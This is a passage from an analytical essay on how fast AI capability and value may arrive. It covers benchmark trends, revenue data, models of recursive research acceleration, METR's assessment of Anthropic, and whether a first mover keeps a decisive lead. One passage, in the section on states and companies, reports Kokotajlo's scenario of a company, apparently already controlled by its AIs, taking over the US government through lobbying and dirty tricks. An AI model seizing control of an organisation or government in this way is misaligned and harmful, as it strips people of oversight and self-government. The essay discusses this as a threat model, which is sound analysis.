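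Grace also found that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. High-temperature superconductors, for example, brought a jump in 1987 and then much faster progress than before. She warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the years just after a breakthrough may bring further valuable steps, which other teams could take.

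The two AI trends in the study had no substantial jumps. The best chess programs improved very smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in labelling images. The historical record suggests that a sudden leap in value would be unusual but not absurd. It offers little more evidence about AGI, partly because the study included very few measures of overall value, and partly because no earlier technology could do general intellectual work.

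### Reasoning models

If AI has had a recent final insight, the best candidate is the reasoning model. Developers train this kind of language model to work through a problem at length before answering, and reward it for getting the right result. OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, was the first well-known example.

OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of o1 by November 2023, more than a year before the full release, though the model looked like a sudden advance to outsiders. Laboratories usually test an idea on small models first and do large training runs only occasionally, so an improvement that is gradual inside a company may reach the public all at once. Customers also had useful language models before o1, so the method added to an existing market.

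The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to look for a jump. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In a later analysis, from September 2026, it finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

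| Model | Date | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate. Progress therefore seems to have sped up once and then stayed fairly steady. Reasoning models may have caused the speedup, since OpenAI was developing them at about that time, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Either way, the index fits a faster series of steps better than a single leap.

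Such an index could miss a threshold, because it averages over many abilities and includes only tests that somebody has thought of. The missing ability might hardly affect the average until a system had it. Yudkowsky would also expect the index to have been smooth so far if nobody has found the missing part yet.

### A test that moved suddenly

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), and in the paper's April revision the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. The foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had reached 30.16% by July 24. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's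 standard conditions.

In about six months, AI went from almost complete failure to solving most of a test designed to expose one of its weaknesses. If the missing part were the ability to learn the rules of an unfamiliar situation, finding it would look roughly like this. But the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and the broader index kept rising at about its usual rate.

Steady improvement can produce a sudden rise on one test. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 is the subject of a minor paper and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although both take one year. A sudden rise can also occur on a puzzle that needs ten correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right half the time solves about 0.1% of such puzzles, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%.

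The software around a model also matters. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing its working memory. A company that supplied the last missing tool might seem to have produced a large gain in ability, even though nearly all the work had gone into the model.

Alexander's example also gives Yudkowsky's side some support. If society changes only when ability passes a certain level, customers would see little value one year and a great deal the next, even if the underlying progress were smooth. But a rival slightly behind on the same curve would soon pass that level too.

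### Why the two sides disagree about revenue

Income is a more direct measure of value than test scores, but the two sides disagree about whether it is evidence about a final insight. Christiano expects AI to earn more and more in many industries well before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so each year of rising revenue fits his prediction. In the debate, he complained that Yudkowsky expected extraordinary events at the end without saying what couldn't happen before then.

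Income from general AI could be evidence for gradualism. Suppose a believer in a final insight expects this income to level off somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year until the insight arrives, and considers each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Income of $100 billion rules out the lowest four ranges, so the believer had given it only a one-in-three chance of getting that high. A gradualist who was sure that income would pass $100 billion had given this a probability of one. Reaching $100 billion therefore favours gradualism by three to one.

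Alexander reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Someone who started with that estimate would lower it to one in seven after this evidence.

Someone who thinks the last insight holds most of the value can object to the starting assumption. A person can believe that AGI needs a missing part without having any view about how much money other AI systems will make in the meantime, just as a geologist can expect a major earthquake without predicting house prices in the years before it. On this view, chatbots and programming assistants are ordinary software, and they might earn as much as the internet did without being early forms of AGI.

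It was also never plausible that AI income would level off at $10 million. Translation alone is said to be a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s. If the believer had expected income to level off somewhere between $10 billion and $10 trillion, reaching $100 billion would rule out only one of the three tenfold ranges in between. The chance of a fast takeoff would then fall from one in three to one in four. Someone who had expected a plateau in the trillions would have no reason to change their estimate.

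Both sides have a point, but "it could be anything" can't be the answer at every level of income, because if AI without the missing part transformed the economy, the missing part would no longer mark the point where most of the value appears. Yudkowsky gave some idea of his limit. He said that a world Christiano described, in which AI probably earned trillions and attracted trillions in investment, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but he could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry without AGI.

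### What the developers earn

An informal forecast put the 2023 revenue of all large general-purpose AI systems at about $1 billion. The leading companies now earn many times that, although the most recent figures are the least certain. The usual measure, annualised revenue, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Company | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
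| 2024 | OpenAI | $6 billion | Company statement |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion | Company statement |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |

OpenAI's chief financial officer gave the company figures, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The Anthropic figure is from *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). The two latest OpenAI figures are from *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026).

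If both of those figures are right, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by about three quarters between reports less than seven weeks apart. But the reports may not have measured the same thing, so it would be unwise to rely much on the comparison. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, when it had planned for 10 times. Growth of 80 times a year means roughly tripling every quarter.

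Growth with surges like these isn't perfectly smooth. In the 2021 debate, Christiano suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky considered betting that the growth would be jumpier, but they never agreed on terms. He also pointed out that competition makes revenue an imperfect test. A surge can come from new customers or a price change as well as from a better model.

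The figures are harder to reconcile with the pure final insight profile, because customers already pay for systems that everyone in this debate would call unfinished. If the latest reports are correct, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, which is more than the $100 billion in the calculation above but far less than the trillions that Yudkowsky thought his model ruled out.

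Even so, most of the value could lie ahead. The two companies' combined revenue is less than 0.3% of the roughly $50 trillion a year the world spends on human labour. If customers get ten times as much value from AI as they pay for it, that value is still under 3% of that spending. An AI that could do all of this work would therefore be worth far more than all the AI on sale today, whether developers reach it through one discovery or a long series of improvements.

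## Value that arrives late without a single insight

A long series of improvements can put most of the value at the end, even if none of them stands out and nobody finds the missing part that the threshold argument depends on. If the yearly value of AI doubles every six months for five years, it ends up 1,024 times as high as it started. About half of the increase comes in the last six months, because each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones together.

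If the doublings also get shorter, even more of the value comes late. Many researchers expect the doublings to shorten once AI does much of AI research.

### The research feedback loop

AI companies already use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This speeds up research and so produces better systems, which can then take over more of the research.

As long as people have to do part of the work, they limit the pace. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly, and researchers move to the tasks that remain, research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does 50% of the tasks, ten times as fast at 90% and twenty times as fast at 95%. Even if automation rises by five percentage points every year, the step from 90% to 95% adds more speed than all the earlier steps together. These speedups are upper limits, since researchers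 also need chips for experiments and time to run them.

### When progress accelerates

Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025) measure this with a returns parameter, r, in their report for the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* This parameter is the number of times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Performance doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking.

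One doubling of performance takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so the total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, because the chips they run on now do twice as much. If the number of chips stays fixed, then

Time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

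If r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. At r = 1 the doublings all take the same time, and below 1 they get longer. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson call this acceleration a *software intelligence explosion* because it needs no additional hardware.

The table shows how much r matters if the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as good.

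| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years | 43 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 years | 14 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 4.8 months | 5 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months | 1.3 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months | Half a day |

With r = 2, the first five doublings take 2.8 months and the next five take about two weeks. If each doubling were worth the same amount of money, half of the value would arrive in those two weeks. If value rose in proportion to performance, about half would arrive with the tenth doubling, which takes little more than a day. Progress would still be continuous in both cases.

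Taken literally, any r above 1 leads to infinite performance in a finite time, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do, but they don't know how far away that limit is. They also note that progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months before slowing down.

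### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson built an earlier model of the whole takeoff, including the years before AI can do all the research. His report for Open Philanthropy treats takeoff as a distance that developers cover at a certain speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* they need to train AGI than to train an AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. Effective compute combines three inputs:

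Effective compute = quality of the algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. With human investment alone, he expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year, so the takeoff would last eight years. When he modelled investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, the estimate rose to twelve years. Adding AI's contribution to research and economic growth brought it down to five.

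He then ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years. The estimate fell partly because, if AGI is easy to train, the distance from the 20% system can't be very large. He used his judgment to adjust the results for things the model left out, such as sudden discoveries and delays in deployment, and arrived at these probabilities.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI software and hardware research |
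|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

Davidson gave a one-in-five chance that takeoff would take less than ten months, and the same chance that it would take more than ten years. His model's median date for AGI was 2043, and some of its inputs are now out of date, but it is still useful for showing that a very fast takeoff doesn't require a final insight. The model assumes that progress is continuous, and some of its runs still had takeoffs of under a year. This was mostly because the gap to AGI was small and a company could cross it by buying a larger share of the world's chips, or because AI was already doing much of the research.

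### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r for fully automated research yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from research by people. They compare how fast software improved in a field with how fast the research effort grew. For image recognition, they use an Epoch AI analysis with a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

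These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that improvements made after the main training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4.

However, computing power was growing quickly during the years these estimates cover, so researchers could run more experiments every year and find easy improvements at each new scale of computing. With a fixed number of chips they would have neither advantage, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. At the bottom of this range each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 71% as long. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people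 don't intervene, though they were hesitant to give a number.

Fixed hardware may limit progress less than it seems. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if useful experiments have to keep growing along with the best models, more efficient algorithms won't allow many more of them.

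Training time is another limit, since a large model can take months to train. Suppose the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. An endless series of runs would then take 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months in total. At 75%, it would take eight months. To shorten its runs, though, a company has to use some of its efficiency gains for speed instead of better models. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period from fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. On these figures, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

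### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of AI's value will come from outside research. Even rich countries spend only a few percent of their output on research and development, and most paid work is not research. Economies also grow by adding workers and equipment, and AI that did ordinary jobs would in effect add a great many workers. Its earnings would pay for more chips and other equipment, which would raise output further.

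Erdil and Barnett also think that researchers' jobs are harder to automate than they look. Besides reasoning abstractly, researchers handle equipment, coordinate with other people and deal with problems that nobody has clearly defined. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so companies would already be earning a lot from broad automation by the time they had automated research, and the value profile would be fairly gradual.

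This argument is more convincing for research in general than for AI research. AI researchers work mostly on computers, can often test their results automatically, and work for the companies that have the best AI. Research also doesn't need to be a large part of the economy to determine when the value arrives. If a few thousand automated researchers produced an AI that could do every office job, its value would come from those jobs.

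Bottlenecks are a more direct problem for the feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments limit the pace of research, a million extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. More chips require more factories, data centres and electricity. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects.

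The loop might also run quickly for a while and then stall. Suppose a training run needs two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency roughly doubles, and it can't improve much further until AI can help with the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

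AI agents may be making only the easy improvements so far. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to a robot that picks low-hanging apples. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The models added little. People had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of work.

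Even if the loop keeps going, its gains may not reach customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI could become extremely good at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while improving slowly at less orderly work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

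### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and ask how much one extra point on it would have to increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is

Return to research × increase in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

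The return to research plays the same role as r, but it measures only the efficiency of training. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The 6.5 is how much the index responds to better algorithms. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each index point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. The company's best models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure may be lower.

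But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result also describes research that people still lead, so it doesn't show what r will be once AI does all of it.

### Measurements at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several signs that AI is doing more of the company's research. Cunningham and colleagues cite two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and in April 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from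 under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

None of this directly measures how much faster AI is improving. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, then by the formula above, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because staff also use Claude for work they lead, or smaller, because experiments still take time.

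Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the company's report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

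METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that on well-specified tasks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

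The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change.

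These findings seem to conflict with the steady rise in Epoch AI's public index. The blogger thezvi suggests an explanation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one step up, but the acceleration is clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, doubling research effort would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the new model were less than about five index points ahead of the old one. But people tend to exaggerate such gains, and a researcher who finishes tasks twice as fast doesn't double the company's research if experiments take as long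 as before.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it could help other companies go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

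The measurements are good evidence that the loop exists and has become stronger, but much weaker evidence that it can sustain itself, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new rate.

### Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats METR's result as a sign that takeoff is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, less than a year will separate the automation of AI research from the automation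 of office work.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a great deal. Its original scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened only slightly.

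The forecasters admit that METR's finding surprised them. Even the most aggressive version of their August model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Among the model runs that match METR's figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Extending the trend in staff members' reported productivity gives mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) criticises the AI Futures model for depending too heavily on uncertain inputs. Changing one input could move that model's forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has 8 inputs instead of 33. Its forecast of about 2032 predates the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, so that date may be too late.

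In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam disputes the forecasts with data on everyday work at two other companies, OpenAI and Google. He finds that real tasks are much messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can complete only much shorter ones, measured by the time a person would need. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

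Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so both could be right. AI may be improving very quickly at work that computers can check and more slowly at the rest. This would favour a longer takeoff than the AI Futures Project expects, because its forecast requires fast progress on all white-collar work. But AI research includes many tasks that computers can check, so the loop could still become stronger before most office work changes much.

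Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people most worried about such an acceleration usually think the extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months. The redactions are a good reason not to treat 2027 as settled, but a short takeoff is still a serious possibility, and the case for it no longer depends only on theory.

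### Capability before income

If a company's software improves a thousandfold in a few months, its revenue can't keep pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, with some exceptions such as Anthropic. Suppose a company takes in $70 billion a year when it fully automates its research, and its revenue keeps growing at that rate. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, its software becomes 1,024 times as good in 3.3 months. By then its annual revenue has risen only to about $95 billion, and it has taken in about $23 billion since automating its research.

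Sales might grow faster than this, since a much better product would attract more customers, but Davidson's reasons for expecting slow adoption would still apply. So would his point that a laboratory may keep its best system for its own research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration comes from unreleased models trained between July and October 2026. These models help Anthropic build the next one, but the company doesn't yet earn anything by selling them.

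Investors can pay for some of the capability in advance. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already finance most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. A company can therefore develop transformative AI without having earned much, but its investors then expect a share of the later profits.

If r is 0.7 instead, the same improvement takes four and a half years. Revenue that tripled every year for that long would pass $9 trillion a year, which probably overstates what any company could achieve, but a company could still earn a lot in that time with much slower growth. The team that completes the improvement would have equally good software in both cases, but in the fast case it would not yet have earned most of its money.

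## Whether being first gives a lasting lead

How much the first team to develop transformative AI can earn afterward depends on how long its rivals stay behind and what the team does in that time.

A lead can be measured in clock time (how long the second team needs to get to where the first team is now) or in capability (how much better the first team's system is today). When progress speeds up, a lead can shrink by one measure and grow by the other.

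### An argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slow takeoff could still produce a single winner, even though many firms would advance together and copy from each other. He accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster, but still gave a chance of at least 30% that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

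His evidence is mostly military. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.

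No state ever got thirty years ahead in technology, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if technology moves ten times as fast, a three-year lead is equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the old pace. At a hundred times the pace, a lead of less than four months is enough, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

Kokotajlo also gave reasons to think a company could keep its lead for several years. He expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet", using whatever the rest of the world published while keeping their own discoveries secret. Investors or governments would fund them, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind, which was then losing about $1 billion a year. He didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research, because spies would still be dealing with people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still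 took four more years to build its first bomb. He thinks secrets leak much less easily from an AI project than from a whole economy like England's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

The comparison with states overstates the advantage of a leading AI company. A country thirty years ahead has better steel, engines and radios, whereas an AI company three years ahead in software still buys its chips and electricity from others. Kokotajlo also miscalculated when he equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying six months by 10 and 100 gives 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below the thirty years he thinks a conqueror needs.

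### How a growing lead can shrink

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in clock time.

In Kokotajlo's model, a team makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. The team can publish a new idea, which lets every team use it, or hoard it. Suppose all teams hoard everything and each team's stock of ideas doubles every year. If the leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100, the lead is 100 ideas, or one year. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The lead has grown to 800 ideas but is still one year. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

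Real teams get most of their ideas from outside. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research. It is as if a strong wind pushed both cars equally and provided most of their acceleration. Everyone speeds up, and the leader's few secrets are worth less and less time:

Lead in months = lead in ideas / ideas the follower gains each month

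If the leader is 120 ideas ahead and the follower gains 10 a month, the lead is 12 months. If everyone's pace rises tenfold, the follower gains 100 ideas a month, and the lead shrinks to 2.4 months even if the leader's advantage doubles to 240 ideas.

How far the lead shrinks depends on the share of new ideas that the leader finds and hoards itself. Call this share s. If both teams draw on public research and differ only in their own discoveries, then as the pace of progress rises by a factor of m, the lead in ideas grows by a factor of m^s. This gives

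New lead in months = old lead in months × m^(s − 1)

The table shows the formula's results for a 12-month lead. The last row shows the lead a team would need if thirty years was enough at the old pace.

| Share of new ideas the leader finds itself | Lead at 10 times the pace | Lead at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 3.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 30% | 2.4 months | 0.5 months |
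| 10% | 1.5 months | 0.2 months |
| *Lead needed* | *36 months* | *3.6 months* |

A one-year lead is long enough only if progress becomes a hundred times faster and the leader finds at least about three quarters of its new ideas itself. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

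One reader asked him whether power might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. He agreed that it might and called his model "a bit janky". But the answer is the same either way, because thirty years' worth of ideas at the old pace takes three years at ten times the pace. In the 10% case, the leader's advantage in ideas grows by only about a quarter while the pace rises tenfold, so a leader that started with a thirtieth of the lead it needed would end with about a twenty-fourth.

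### States and companies

Kokotajlo withdrew only the claim that a leader could easily keep its lead. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common now. In the *Review* he also reports that, to his surprise, Christiano agreed with him about major countries. Christiano thought a world power could well pull ahead in technology and then easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. His doubts were about smaller organisations such as companies.

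A large state has two advantages over a company here. Much of the world's research may already take place inside its borders, which makes s larger. It can also tax the firms that sell AI and spend the money on a secret project. A company that keeps its discoveries secret gives up sales, while its competitors can spend their revenue on more chips. The company can limit this loss by selling the use of a model without revealing how it works, as search engines do with their algorithms.

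Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it. The company would use lobbying and activism, which its technology would make more effective, and perhaps some dirty tricks. He usually assumes that the AIs have taken control of the company first.

He also thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. The table doesn't support this if the company starts a year ahead and its share stays at 30%. At a hundred times the pace, its lead would be about two weeks, but it would need more than three months. The claim is more plausible if the company's share rises, which could happen if its own AI did more and more of its research or if other companies stopped publishing.

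The followers could also pool their discoveries and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because he thought AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking to each other. If such a coalition succeeded, it would in effect be the leading project.

### Three months behind

Faster progress shortens a lead in Kokotajlo's model, but it also makes each remaining month of the lead worth more. For example, the model of racing developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes an 18-month path from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates along the path because computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research, so a developer is only halfway after about 15 months. A rival three months behind on the same path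 is therefore only halfway when the leader finishes.

Gan's equations also give the positions of the two at earlier dates.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Progress of a rival three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 4% |
| 9 | 18% | 10% |
| 12 | 29% | 18% |
| 15 | 49% | 29% |
| 18 | 100% | 49% |

The leader is three months ahead in every row, but its lead in capability grows from about 6 percentage points to 51. Customers might see little difference between the two systems in month 9, but they would almost certainly notice it by month 18.

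This assumes that the rival also gets its computing power three months late. If the rival instead has as many chips as the leader on every date but starts three months later, it does its early work with more chips than the leader had at that stage. By Gan's equations, it would then be 71% of the way when the leader finished, and would finish about five weeks later. Growth in computing power helps both developers and shortens the time between them, like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy.

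A large gap in capability may bring only a modest commercial advantage. In Gan's model, each month of head start raises a developer's odds of winning the market, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A three-month lead over two otherwise equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%. But Gan set the strength of this effect so that developers in the model would race at an assumed speed, rather than estimating it from customer data. The formula also counts only months, so it gives the same result whether a rival is nearly as capable as the leader or only halfway there.

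### RAND's model of two economies

A leader can extend its lead through income as well as ideas, because it can spend that income on more chips. Sytsma (2026) models this for two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. A *decisive economic advantage* is an early lead that compounds until the follower has no realistic way to catch up. The term concerns wealth and productivity, and doesn't imply that the leader can coerce others.

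The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Some versions add other capital, such as factories. Each gap tends to close as knowledge spreads and the follower invests, but each also tends to widen the others. Better AI is used more widely, and that use provides experience for improving it. A richer economy can also buy more hardware.

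Suppose first that chips are plentiful and that a lead in AI quality doesn't widen by itself. The leader then pulls away if

(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > (closing rate of the quality gap) × (closing rate of the use gap)

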